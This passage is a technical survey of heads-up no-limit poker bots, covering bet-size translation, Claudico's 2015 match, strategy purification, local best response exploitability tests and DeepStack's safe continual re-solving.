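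The larger losses come later in the hand. Suppose the opponent bets $109 and the bot calls. The pot is now $230, with $885 left in each stack, but the bot keeps playing its strategy for a $36 pot with $982 left in each stack. On the turn, the opponent bets $452, the smallest amount that the bot will treat as all-in. This bluff risks $452 to win $230, so it makes money if the bot folds more than 66% of the time. In the abstract game, the bot faces a $982 bet into a $36 pot, where calling 3.5% of the time is enough to make bluffing unprofitable, so it can fold nearly every hand.

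Schnizlein and colleagues wrote a program, naïvePA, that does this without looking at its cards. It calls until the flop and folds if the bot bets there. Otherwise it makes the largest bet that the bot will treat as pot-sized, and on the turn it makes the smallest bet that the bot will treat as all-in. NaïvePA won $27.01 a hand, or about 13,500 mbb/h. This is a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, and it is 18 times what a player loses by always folding.

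Their remedy was soft translation, which picks at random between the nearest size below the real bet and the nearest size above. For a real bet $b$ between $b_1$ and $b_2$, the weights are

$$w_1=\frac{b_1/b-b_1/b_2}{1-b_1/b_2},\qquad w_2=\frac{b/b_2-b_1/b_2}{1-b_1/b_2}$$

and the probability of choosing $b_1$ is $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$. If the bot knows bets of half the pot and the full pot, and the opponent bets three quarters, the weights are 1/3 and 1/2. The bot then treats the bet as half the pot 40% of the time. It sticks with the same choice for the rest of the hand, since otherwise its own earlier actions might make no sense in the abstract game.

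The table shows how much each of four opponents won from the bot under the two rules. The second opponent used the bot's own strategy, except that within each range of bet sizes it bet the maximum when its hand was in the top quarter and the minimum otherwise. The last two were ordinary bots built by solving games with a different bet size.

| Opponent | Won from hard translation (mbb/h) | Won from soft translation (mbb/h) |
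|---|---|---|
| NaïvePA, which ignores its cards | 13,505 | −2,830 |
| Bets large with good hands, small otherwise | 2,710 | 750 |
| Ordinary bot betting 75% of the pot | 5 | 35 |
| Ordinary bot betting 125% of the pot | −5 | −10 |

Soft translation also lowered exploitability in no-limit Leduc hold'em, where exploitability can be computed exactly, for all eight betting menus tested and in both seats. The improvement was sometimes modest. With fcpa, exploitability in the second seat fell only from $1.04 to $0.93 a hand, where each player antes $1.

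### The pseudo-harmonic formula

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, replaced these rules of thumb with a formula derived from simplified poker games. In one game, the pot is 1 and the first player is equally likely to hold a winning or losing hand. Only the first player knows which. They may bet $x$, and the second player then calls or folds. A bluff risks $x$ to win 1, so the second player makes bluffs break even on average by calling with probability $1/(1+x)$.

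Now suppose the second player has solved the game only for bets of $A$ and $B$, on either side of $x$. To call $x$ at the right rate, they should treat it as $A$ with a probability $f$ that satisfies

$$\frac{f}{1+A}+\frac{1-f}{1+B}=\frac{1}{1+x}$$

which gives the pseudo-harmonic mapping:

$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

All sizes are fractions of the pot. For a bet of three quarters of the pot, between half and full,

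$$f(0.75)=\frac{0.25\times1.5}{0.5\times1.75}=\frac37$$

The bot treats the 0.75-pot bet as a half-pot bet 3/7 of the time and as a pot-sized bet otherwise. In the simplified game, it calls half-pot bets 2/3 of the time and pot-sized bets 1/2 of the time. Overall, it calls 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7 of the time, which is the required frequency, $1/(1+0.75)$.

Ganzfried and Sandholm found that this mapping was much less exploitable than earlier ones and did about as well against the 2012 competition entries. Most leading programs soon adopted it. In 2018, Brown and colleagues tested the same three-quarter bet in a shortened game that ends after the flop betting, where they could compute exploitability exactly. They describe a randomised version of the pseudo-harmonic rule as the least exploitable known method that needs no computation during play. But solving the game again after the bet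 was clearly better, as long as the calculation allowed the opponent more than one way to continue.

The formula gets the calling rate right in a game with one bet. In hold'em, more betting can follow a call, and the bot then has the wrong pot size whichever bet size it chose. If the pot was 1, a three-quarter-pot bet and a call make it 2.5, but the bot continues with a strategy for a pot of 2 or 3. Schmid argues that such a bot can't properly work out its pot odds, the price of a call compared with what it stands to win.

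### Claudico against the professionals

In April and May 2015, Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of four of the best human specialists in heads-up no-limit: Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the players and dealt each one the cards that Claudico held against his partner. Together, the humans won by 732,713 chips, or 91.6 mbb/h.

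Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, calls the humans' win relatively decisive, and statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Those significance levels imply a 95% margin of error between 92 and 109 mbb/h. Claudico's true rate of loss to these players could therefore have been anywhere from about zero to about 200 mbb/h, and whether the match counts as a defeat or a statistical tie depends on the significance level used. Two of the four players had won by wider margins against other humans. Kim had beaten another professional by 139 mbb/h over 15,000 hands, and Polk had won a match of the same length by 247 mbb/h.

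In one hand, Claudico mistakenly folded an ace and a four before the flop because it was working from the wrong pot size. It had put in about half of its 20,000 chips, but it had translated the opponent's raise to a smaller one, so it was using a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. That player would have to add 13,000 chips to call all-in for a pot of 40,000, so the hand would need to win 32.5% of the time. Claudico had to add only about 10,000 for the same pot, which requires winning 25% of the time. Against the opponent's pair of nines, it would have won about 33% of the time.

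In the other hand, Claudico folded top pair and a flush draw after putting in three quarters of its stack. On the flop, the human had raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in the abstraction. The pseudo-harmonic rule had about a 3% chance of mapping that raise to a call, and it did so here, so Claudico no longer accounted for most of the chips it had committed. Small bets generally carry this risk. If the nearest sizes in the abstraction are a check and a quarter of the pot, the rule maps a bet of a fifth of the pot to a check one time in six.

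Polk went through the logs with Ganzfried afterwards and agreed that both folds were reasonable for the pot that Claudico's strategy assumed. He seemed to regard this mismatch between the real and assumed pots as the program's biggest weakness. Some versions of Alberta's Hyperborean tried to limit the problem by making a bet they wouldn't otherwise have made, to bring the real pot back into line with the abstract one, but this meant making a bad bet. Claudico had a better solution, but only for the last round, the river, which it solved during play starting from the correct pot. Polk considered the river Claudico's strongest round, except for the large bluffs it made without regard to which cards it held.

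### Purification

Many of these programs also altered the solution before playing it. Purification always plays the most probable action at each decision point. Thresholding removes only actions whose probability is below a cut-off, such as 15%. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, argue that small probabilities often come from the abstraction or from a solver that hasn't finished, and are better ignored. Their purified program won the total bankroll event in 2010, and it beat a version of itself with a 15% threshold by 80 mbb/h.

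Purification can make the program easier to exploit, because its actions reveal more about its cards. In the simplified game above, suppose the first player can bet half the pot. At equilibrium they always bet a winning hand and bluff with a third of their losing ones. The opponent calls two thirds of the time, and the first player wins 2/3 of a pot on average. Purification removes the bluffs, since checking a losing hand is more probable than betting it. The first player now bets only winning hands, so an opponent who knows this always folds to a bet, and the first player's average drops to half a pot.

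For limit hold'em, Ganzfried and colleagues obtained exact measurements of how purification affects exploitability. Purification raised the exploitability of a Hyperborean strategy from 235 to 437 mbb/h. (Johanson and colleagues give a lower figure, 135, for Hyperborean's 2010 run-off entry.) It lowered the exploitability of Ganzfried and colleagues' own program, GS6, from 464 to 350, and a 15% threshold gave the lowest figure, 318. They suggest that GS6 used a coarser abstraction, so its solution contained more errors for purification to remove. On this evidence, purification can help or hurt, and a designer cannot tell which without calculating exploitability.

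No-limit designers had no such calculation, so they tuned their programs against other programs. Brown and colleagues noticed that purification could give odd results when a program had many bet sizes. If the program calls with probability 0.25 and splits 0.65 among four bet sizes, none above 0.2, purification selects the call even though betting is more likely overall. Tartanian7 therefore chose first between folding, calling and betting, with an extra preference for folding, and then picked a size if it bet. Against the two strongest 2013 programs, it won an average of 71 mbb/h with this method, compared with 37 with ordinary purification. Brown and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that all these techniques can increase exploitability, but added that opponents may find it hard to exploit.

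Baby Tartanian8's full strategy took up 16 terabytes, but the competition allowed only 200 gigabytes. To make it fit, Brown and Sandholm purified it by storing just one action for every decision point after the flop. They kept the probabilities only for the first round, which needed 170 kilobytes. Lisý and Bowling expected the purified strategy to be highly exploitable, but they did not test it.

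### What the competitions could rank

In February 2016, the organisers announced that Baby Tartanian8 had won the total bankroll event and come third in the run-off. They revised the run-off result in August. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, explains that the extra matches meant to separate the top four had all used the same sequence of cards, because he had generated random seeds in the wrong format. After new matches, Baby Tartanian8 came first, Slumbot second, and Act1, by the independent programmer Tim Reiff, third.

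The differences were statistically significant but very small. Slumbot lost to the winner by 12 ± 10 mbb/h, and Act1 lost to the other two by an average of 17 ± 14. The margin in every match among the three was at most 24 mbb/h. Margins at the top were also small in 2014. Tartanian7 beat all 13 opponents that year, by as much as 1,819 mbb/h, but its closest win was by 20 ± 16.

Close results like these are less reassuring because most of the programs were not looking for each other's weaknesses. Of the 17 programs in the 2010 competition whose makers described them, 15 played a fixed strategy throughout. The leading programs also had much in common. The top three in 2016 all relied on abstraction and CFR and split the game into separate parts by flop. A fault they shared would not necessarily make any of them lose to the others. Lisý and Bowling add that the rankings can depend on details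 of the tournament, such as a cap on the winnings counted from any one opponent.

The 2009 translation experiment shows that matches between ordinary bots can fail to reveal large weaknesses. The bot with hard translation finished within about 5 mbb/h of even against two opponents that used unfamiliar bet sizes, but a program that ignored its own cards could win 13,500 mbb/h from it. The winner of the previous year's competition also used hard translation and finished 110 mbb/h ahead of the runner-up.

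In 2013, Johanson wrote that meaningful progress on abstraction and translation would need something like the exact exploitability measurements in limit hold'em. He proposed a smaller no-limit game, similar to hold'em but small enough to solve, in which researchers could test each technique separately. They would have had to rebuild Slumbot and Hyperborean to play it.

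## The local best response test and what it found in 2016

Nobody could compute the exploitability of the competition's no-limit bots, but Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling found a way to get a lower bound with little computation. Their test program, local best response (LBR), plays ordinary hands against a bot while consulting the bot's complete strategy. In 2016, they ran LBR against four bots from the competition, and it won more than three big blinds a hand from each.

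### How LBR chooses an action

LBR has no access to the bot's cards. At the start of a hand, it gives equal weight to every pair of private cards the bot could hold, excluding pairs that contain any of LBR's own cards. Each time the bot acts, LBR looks up how likely the bot was to take that action with each possible pair and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

When it is LBR's turn, it puts a value on each of its options. Folding counts as zero, so chips already in the pot are no longer anyone's loss. Write $P$ for the size of the pot, $c$ for the amount LBR must add to call, and $w$ for its chance of winning at a showdown. Before the river, LBR finds $w$ by dealing out every possible combination of the remaining public cards. On the flop, there are 990 pairs of turn and river cards for each hand the bot might hold. If LBR calls and nobody bets again, it wins the pot with probability $w$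 and otherwise loses what it added:

$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c$$

For each bet or raise, LBR also needs to know how often the bot would fold. It looks this up for every hand in the range and takes the weighted average, $f$. It then multiplies the weight of each hand by the probability that the bot would not fold it. This gives the range LBR would face if the bot stayed in, and a new chance of winning, $w'$. A raise of $b$ chips on top of the call is worth

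$$U(b)=fP+(1-f)\left[w'(P+b)-(1-w')(c+b)\right]$$

LBR takes the option with the highest value, and folds if none is worth more than zero.

Suppose all the public cards are out, the pot is 100 chips, and LBR has nothing to call. Of every 100 hands the bot might hold, LBR beats 60 and loses to 40. Checking is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 chips. Now suppose that, facing a bet of 100, the bot would fold 44 of the 60 weaker hands and 16 of the 40 stronger ones. The bot folds 60% of the time, and LBR beats only 16 of the 40 hands that remain, so its chance of winning after a call is 40%. The bet is worth

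$$0.6\times100+0.4\times(0.4\times200-0.6\times100)=68$$

so LBR bets. When the bot calls, LBR wins only 20 chips on average, and it would have won 40 from the same hands by checking. The bet is still better overall because the bot folds 16 hands that would have won.

LBR repeats the calculation for every bet size it is allowed. If a bet of 200 made the bot fold 75% of the time and left LBR a 30% chance of winning when called, it would be worth 62.5 chips, so LBR would stay with the smaller bet. The same rule can lead LBR to bluff. If its hand can never win at a showdown, checking is worth nothing, but a bet of 100 that makes the bot fold 60% of the time is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips.

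These values assume that both players check or call for the rest of the hand. The calculation treats even a raise by the bot as a call. LBR can therefore choose badly, particularly early in a hand, when most of the betting is still to come. The lower bound is still valid, because LBR and the bot play out the rest of the hand with real bets, and only the chips LBR actually wins count towards its score.

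It can be hard to obtain exact probabilities from bots that translate unfamiliar bets at random, so LBR queries these bots several times and averages the answers. Because the bot makes a fresh random choice for the action it takes, the queries reveal nothing about how it translated the bet.

### Checks on simple players

Lisý and Bowling first tried LBR on three players that ignore their cards. One always calls, one calls half the time and otherwise makes a random raise, and one picks a random legal action. They varied the bets available to LBR, and in some runs they made it check or call until the turn, the third betting round. The table shows LBR's winnings in big blinds per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

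| LBR's options | LBR chooses from | Always call | Half call, half raise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | First round | 0 | 7.1 ± 0.5 | 15.7 ± 0.4 |
| Fold, call | Turn | 0 | 16.2 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.7 |
| Fcpa | First round | 34.0 ± 0.5 | 23.1 ± 0.5 | 39.1 ± 0.6 |
| Fcpa | Turn | 49.0 ± 0.4 | 24.4 ± 0.6 | 80.7 ± 0.7 |

The first column is the most useful check, because always calling is known to be exploitable for about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR won nothing when it could not bet. With the fcpa menu (fold, call, pot-sized bet and all-in), it won 34 when it could bet from the first round, 49 when it had to wait until the turn, and the full 50 when it had to wait until the river.

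Waiting helps because LBR is greedy. Against an opponent who never folds, it goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning is above one half. Suppose that chance is 55% before the flop. Betting all 200 big blinds immediately wins (0.55 − 0.45) × 200 = 20 big blinds on average. But if half of the possible boards would raise the chance to 80% and the other half would lower it to 30%, LBR could wait for all the cards, bet only on the good boards, and win an average of ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) × 200 = 60 big blinds, minus a fraction of a big blind for the hands it checked down.

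The random player loses the most, 80.7 big blinds a hand. After an all-in bet it can only fold or call, so it folds half of its hands, including ones that were certain to win. Waiting doesn't always help LBR against it. When LBR could only fold or call, having to call everything in the first two rounds cut its winnings from 15.7 to 2.2 big blinds a hand.

### The competition bots

Lisý and Bowling tested the University of Alberta's Hyperborean entries from 2013 and 2014, and two of the top three bots from 2016, Slumbot and Act1. All four used card abstraction, a betting abstraction and translation. The researchers had asked the programmers of all three top bots to take part. Eric Jackson and Tim Reiff built an interface through which LBR could query Slumbot and Act1, but the winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not available before the paper's deadline.

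They gave LBR one of four menus:

- fold and call only
- fcpa
- the bet sizes in the bot's own abstraction, which they call "on-tree"
- a menu they call "56 bets", with an all-in bet and 55 fractions of the pot

The fractions in the last menu start at 5% of the pot, and each is 15% larger than the one before, so the largest is about 95 times the pot. LBR considered the minimum bet instead if a fraction was too small to be legal, and an all-in bet if it was too large.

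Each result comes from 2 × 50,000 duplicate hands, in which LBR and the bot played each deal twice, swapping seats in between. To reduce the noise further, Lisý and Bowling averaged the results over all the hands the bot could have held. These two steps narrowed the confidence intervals by about 20%. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals. In the rows marked "Turn", LBR checked or called throughout the first two rounds.

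| LBR's options | LBR chooses from | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | First round | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold, call | Turn | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | 390 ± 55 |
| Fcpa | Turn | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| On-tree | Turn | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | not tested | not tested |
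| 56 bets | First round | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets | Turn | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Every figure is a lower bound on the bot's exploitability, so the highest one in each column is the most informative. The smallest of these four is Act1's 3,302, with a confidence interval that extends down to 3,180. Lisý and Bowling therefore state with 97.5% confidence that each bot's exploitability is above 3,180 mbb/h, which is over four times the 750 mbb/h that a player loses by always folding. The highest estimate for Hyperborean 2013 is nearly seven times the always-fold loss.

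These losses are far greater than expected from the limit results, and they were not apparent from the close matches between the top agents in the no-limit competition.

Except against Act1, LBR won several thousand mbb/h only when it played the first two rounds badly. In the rows marked "Turn", it called every bet before the turn, however large the bet or bad its cards. Yet it won about five times as much from Slumbot this way as when it could choose among all 56 bets from the start. Lisý and Bowling explain that LBR makes large early bets instead of waiting to learn more later in the hand, and that these bets make the bot fold while the pot is still small. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the poker program of that name, adds that calling lets the pot grow, so the bot's later mistakes cost more.

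In another test, LBR could bet only on the flop. It called before the flop, chose from the 56 bets on the flop, and then only folded or called. It won 983 ± 95 mbb/h from Hyperborean 2014, 1,227 ± 79 from Slumbot and 847 ± 78 from Act1. These bots could lose more than a player who always folds, even when LBR could bet in only one of the four rounds.

Which bot was the most exploitable is less clear. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but LBR's best result against Act1 was about 700 mbb/h lower than its best against Slumbot. Moravčík and colleagues describe Act1 as 1,300 mbb/h less exploitable by this measure. The gap varied with the bets LBR could use, so no single number describes it well. It was 1,423 mbb/h with the fcpa menu and 461 mbb/h with the 56 bets from the turn. With the 56 bets from the first round, LBR won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling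 call Act1 the least exploitable bot in their experiments. That fairly describes the best results but doesn't establish that Act1's true exploitability was lower.

### Were the cards or the bets to blame?

When LBR uses the on-tree menu, which contains only the bet sizes in a bot's abstraction, the bot never has to translate a bet, so translation can't explain its losses.

Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb/h when LBR used only bets in the bot's own betting tree and 4,675 when LBR could choose from 56 bets, a difference within the margin of error. Hyperborean 2013 lost 4,743 and 5,062 in the same two tests, so unfamiliar bets added only about 320. Lisý and Bowling did not know the exact betting abstractions of Slumbot and Act1, but a bot's options almost always include the four fcpa actions (fold, call, pot-sized bet and all-in). Using only those actions, LBR won 4,020 from Slumbot, its best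 result against that bot. Against Act1, it won about four fifths as much as in its best result.

Lisý and Bowling conclude that card abstraction accounts for considerably more of the exploitability they found than betting abstraction does. They assume that the bots were close to equilibrium within their abstract games, which leaves the merging of different hands as the remaining source of error. Even when local best response (LBR) could only fold or call, it won between 390 and 1,048 mbb/h by calculating exactly which hands the bot might hold and what its own hand was worth against them.

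We can't tell from the on-tree results how much of the bots' exploitability is an unavoidable result of card abstraction, which merges hands into buckets. Some of it may come from the particular strategy that ordinary CFR finds for those buckets, which CFR-BR showed can account for much of the exploitability in limit hold'em. Some may also come from any changes the designers made to the solution before playing it.

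Schmid instead attributes the bots' heavy losses against LBR to translation. That doesn't fit the two Hyperborean bots, which lost over 4,700 mbb/h without translating anything. But LBR's results may still understate the losses translation can cause. The card-blind program of Schnizlein and colleagues needed two bets to profit from translation, a misleading one on the flop and a second on the turn. LBR values each bet as though no more betting will follow, so it doesn't make the first bet to set up the second.

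### A bot that could tell every hand apart

Lisý and Bowling tested a bot without card abstraction, which kept every hand separate. This made the game so large that they had to use only the fcpa menu and reduce the stacks from 200 to 100 big blinds. According to Moravčík and colleagues, the strategy still took up almost two terabytes and required about 14 years of processor time.

The bot played very well when bets were limited to the four actions in its own menu. That restricted game was small enough to compute an exact best response, which won 90 mbb/h against the bot. For all other bets, the bot used hard translation, which treats a bet as the closest size on the menu. The table shows LBR's results.

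| LBR's options | LBR chooses from | LBR's winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | First round | −424 ± 37 |
| Fold, call | Turn | −819 ± 52 |
| Fcpa, the bot's own menu | Turn | −536 ± 87 |
| 56 bets | First round | 1,607 ± 76 |
| 56 bets | Turn | 2,403 ± 87 |

When restricted to the bot's own set of actions, LBR lost 536 mbb/h, although an exact best response with the same restriction won 90 mbb/h. The bot had a small weakness that LBR couldn't find, and LBR lost much more through its mistakes than it could have won by exploiting that weakness. Anyone who saw only LBR's loss might have concluded that the bot was nearly perfect.

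With the 56 bet sizes, LBR won 2,403 mbb/h from the same bot, over three times what a player loses by always folding. It still won 1,849 mbb/h when limited to fold, call, the minimum bet, all-in, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot. Lisý and Bowling then switched the bot to the randomised soft translation. LBR estimated the bot's probabilities from 10 samples at a time and still won 1,981 ± 224 mbb/h.

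Translation was clearly the problem for this bot. Abstracting either the cards or the bets could therefore leave a bot more exploitable than always folding, and avoiding one kind of abstraction made the other worse. Keeping all the hands separate, for example, took so much memory that the bot had room for only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling thought that closely approximating an equilibrium of the full game would need "a substantial paradigm shift".

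### How LBR can miss a weakness

LBR's results depend heavily on which actions it can choose from. Against the same version of Slumbot, its winnings ranged from 496 to 4,020 mbb/h. Unlike a true best response, which can ignore extra options, LBR can do worse when it has more of them, because a bet that looks best for the moment may end a hand that would have become more profitable later. When it could choose its actions from the first round onward, it won 1,048 mbb/h from Hyperborean 2013 with only fold and call, but 619 when all the bets were added. Moravčík and colleagues report a simpler case in which LBR, with only fold and call, wins just 250 mbb/h from a player who always folds, because that player checks when there is no bet to face. LBR has to bet to win the full 750.

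A tester can try several menus and keep the highest score, but no single menu works best against every opponent. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues, 2020) tested a neural network trained by self-play with the fcpa actions. The researchers first confirmed that their version of LBR reproduced the 2016 results against the random player. With the fcpa menu, LBR then lost 519 ± 81 chips a hand to the network. It lost 867 ± 87 when it could bet only from the turn on, the setting that had worked so well in 2016. With only fold and call, it won 46 ± 26.

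*Approximate Exploitability*, by Timbers, Bard and colleagues, quotes the last two results in mbb/h, but the original paper gives its scores in chips. If the big blind was 100 chips, as in the competition, a win of 46 chips per hand is 460 mbb/h, a much larger weakness than the quoted figure suggests.

The assumption that nobody bets again also makes LBR miss large weaknesses in very weak players. Against the player that calls half the time and raises half the time, regardless of its cards, LBR won at most 24.4 big blinds a hand. Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained a program to learn a best response to the same player, and it won 47.9, about twice as much.

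LBR also has trouble with strong opponents. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, tested it in the small game of Leduc hold'em against strategies from different stages of CFR training. LBR could no longer win once the strategies had trained for 34 iterations, and its results got worse as their training continued, because its own play was too poor to profit from their remaining errors. They also found that waiting no longer helped LBR against a later version of Slumbot.

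Researchers still use LBR as a quick test. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a neural network to choose its own bet sizes rather than pick from a fixed list. LBR lost 1,622.7 ± 158.9 mbb/h to it. The network played about even with the latest version of Slumbot, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h over 900,000 hands. LBR's loss doesn't show that the network is less exploitable than the 2016 version of Slumbot, from which LBR won thousands of mbb/h. LBR may have been unable to find the network's weaknesses, as with the bot that kept every hand separate.

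### Getting access to the strategy

LBR requires the probability that the bot takes each action with every hand it might hold. It can't test human players, who have no such list of probabilities, and it can test a private bot only if the owner cooperates. LBR also uses much more information than a real opponent would have, so a professional who had never seen Act1's strategy could not expect to win 3,302 mbb/h from it.

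For each bet it considers, LBR may need the bot's response with each of 1,326 possible private hands, so playing a hand with 56 bet sizes can take up to about 74,000 times as much computation as playing an ordinary one. This was manageable for the competition bots because they only had to look up stored responses. On Lisý and Bowling's cluster, a batch of 1,000 hands took under half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and up to eight hours with the 56 bet sizes. At that slower rate, a full test of 100,000 hands would take up to 800 hours if the batches ran one after another, but they can all run at the same time.

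A bot that computes its strategy during play can take seconds or minutes to give each answer. The published methods for solving the end of a hand work out the strategy for all of a player's possible hands at once, so LBR needs only one new calculation for each bet it considers. With 56 bets, this multiplies the computation for a hand by about 57, instead of 74,000. Lisý and Bowling estimated that if such a bot could play a hand within a few minutes on one computer, a cluster could produce a reliable LBR result for it.

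## DeepStack and its test against local best response, 2017

DeepStack is a no-limit program that computes its strategy during play instead of looking it up. Researchers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague described it in *Science* in March 2017. The team included Lisý and Bowling, who had just concluded that closely approximating an equilibrium would require a new approach.

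Whenever DeepStack has to act, it starts from the actual pot and cards, so it never has to treat a bet as if it were a different size. It works out a strategy for the next part of the hand, uses it to choose one action, and then discards the strategy. The hard part is making strategies computed at different moments fit together, because individually sensible solutions can combine into an exploitable strategy.

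### Why naive re-solving is unsafe

Unlike a chess program, a poker program has to take into account how the current position was reached, because the right play depends on what the opponent is likely to hold. One simple method is to assume that the opponent has played an equilibrium strategy so far, compute their range on that assumption, and solve the rest of the hand as a new game. Researchers call this unsafe re-solving.

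Milec and colleagues illustrate the danger with a variant of matching pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses between two versions of the game, p and q. Player 1, who doesn't know which version it is, picks heads or tails. Player 2 then guesses the pick without seeing it. The table shows what player 2 wins from player 1.

| Player 2's version and guess | Player 1 picked heads | Player 1 picked tails |
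|---|---|---|
| p, heads | 2 | 0 |
| p, tails | 0 | 1 |
| q, heads | 1 | 2 |
| q, tails | 2 | −1 |

If player 1 picks heads with probability $x$, the four rows are worth $2x$, $1-x$, $2-x$ and $3x-1$ to player 2. Player 1 wants the largest of these to be as small as possible, which happens when $2x=2-x$. Player 1's only equilibrium strategy is therefore to pick heads 2/3 of the time, which holds player 2 to 4/3. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is to choose p 1/3 of the time and q 2/3 of the time, and always guess heads.

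Now suppose that player 1 knows player 2's equilibrium strategy but has forgotten their own, and re-solves the game from the moment of picking. Unsafe re-solving fixes the chance of p at 1/3 and the chance of q at 2/3. For any $x$ from 1/3 to 3/4, player 2 can do no better than guess heads in both versions, and wins

$$\tfrac13(2x)+\tfrac23(2-x)=\tfrac43$$

The $x$ cancels out, so every probability from 1/3 to 3/4 looks equally good, and the solver may return any of them. If it returns 1/3, player 2 can win 5/3 by always choosing q and guessing heads. If it returns 3/4, player 2 can win 3/2 by always choosing p and guessing heads. The error arises because the solver holds the proportions in which player 2 chooses p and q fixed, whatever player 1 does.

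Safe re-solving drops that assumption and limits what the opponent can win. In equilibrium, each version is worth 4/3 to player 2. The solver starts the new game by letting player 2, in either version, take 4/3 and stop, or play on. Player 1 then needs a strategy that makes playing on no better than stopping, so $2x$ and $2-x$ must both be at most 4/3. Only $x=2/3$ satisfies both. Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling introduced this construction, known as a gadget, in 2014.

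The same problem is large in hold'em. Schmid reports an experiment with a version of Nyx, which came second in the 2014 competition's total bankroll event. He and his collaborators re-solved about 2,000 river situations without card abstraction. In each one, they compared the opponent's best-response winnings against the new and old strategies for every possible hand, and found the hand for which the new strategy did worst relative to the old one. With unsafe re-solving, the opponent gained an average of 518.5 ± 49.2 chips with that hand, or about five big blinds, even though the new strategy treated every hand separately and the old one did not. With the gadget, the opponent lost an average of 8.8 ± 2.5 chips even with that hand. Claudico used unsafe re-solving on the river in 2015.

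### What DeepStack keeps between decisions

DeepStack applies safe re-solving at every decision, which is called continual re-solving. Between decisions it keeps only two lists, each with one number for every possible private hand. The first is its own range. The second contains the opponent's counterfactual value for each hand, which is what the opponent could expect to win from this point if they held that hand and had played to get there. These values serve the same purpose as the 4/3 in the guessing game. In each new calculation, the solver deals the opponent a hand and lets them take that hand's stored value or play on.

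At the start of a hand, DeepStack's range is uniform, and the opponent's values are those of being dealt each hand. Moravčík and colleagues then use three rules to keep the lists up to date:

- After its own action, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule, and replaces the opponent's values with the ones it has just computed for that action.
- After a new public card, it removes the hands that have become impossible from its range, and takes the opponent's values for that card from its last solution.
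- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

The last rule makes translation unnecessary. An opponent who plays a best response takes the most valuable action with each hand, so a hand's value before the action is at least as high as its value after any particular bet. Suppose a pair of nines was worth 300 chips to the opponent in DeepStack's last solution, and the opponent then bets 73% of the pot, a size that solution did not include. DeepStack solves the game again from the actual pot, searching for a strategy that keeps the nines' value at or below 300 chips. If the strategy it finds also keeps every other hand at or below its earlier value, the opponent gains nothing by betting the unusual size.

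### The short lookahead and the neural networks

Solving to the end of the hand at every decision would take far too long, so before the flop and on the flop, DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round. On the turn it solves to the end of the hand, but sorts river hands into buckets to save time. On the river it solves the rest of the hand without buckets. It usually considers only a fold, a call, two or three bet sizes and an all-in bet. The resulting game has about 10^7 decision points, and a version of CFR solves it in under five seconds on one consumer graphics card.

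A few well-chosen bet sizes seem to be enough to estimate values on the river. In 100 random river situations, Moravčík and colleagues compared several menus of bet sizes against a longer calculation with nine sizes. After 1,000 iterations, the fcpa menu (fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in) had an absolute error of 25.5 mbb/h, compared with 18.1 for the nine-size menu. Replacing the pot-sized bet with a half-pot bet raised the error to 58.2.

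The solver needs an estimate of what the rest of the hand is worth when the lookahead stops. A chess program can use a single number for each position, but the value of a poker hand depends on both players' ranges. A pair of tens is worth much more against an opponent who often bluffs than against one who bets only with better hands. DeepStack therefore uses a neural network that takes the pot size, the public cards and both ranges, and returns a value for every hand each player might hold. CFR changes the ranges at every iteration, so the solver has to run the network again each time.

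The researchers trained one network for the start of the turn and another for the start of the flop. They generated 10 million turn situations with random cards, pots and ranges, and solved each with the fcpa menu, which took over 175 core-years. They also generated one million flop situations and used the finished turn network to value the positions where the lookahead stopped, so any errors in the turn network could carry over into the flop network. A third network speeds up play before the flop.

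Both main networks sort hands into 1,000 buckets before estimating their values. This brings back a form of card abstraction, but DeepStack uses it only to estimate what happens after the lookahead. It still chooses its action separately for every hand it could hold.

### A theorem without a usable number

Moravčík and colleagues prove that continual re-solving approaches an equilibrium as its calculations become more accurate. If the network's error is below $\delta$ and each calculation runs for $T$ iterations of CFR, then

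$$\varepsilon(\sigma)<k_1\delta+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. The first term covers mistakes in the network's values, and the second covers stopping the solver early. The error $\delta$ is the sum, over all of the opponent's hands, of the differences between the network's values and those of the nearest equilibrium. The bound requires it to stay below $\delta$ in every situation that the solver asks about.

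The supplement to *DeepStack* gives a more detailed version. After $d$ re-solving steps, exploitability is at most

$$(d+1)\frac{k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,\delta$$

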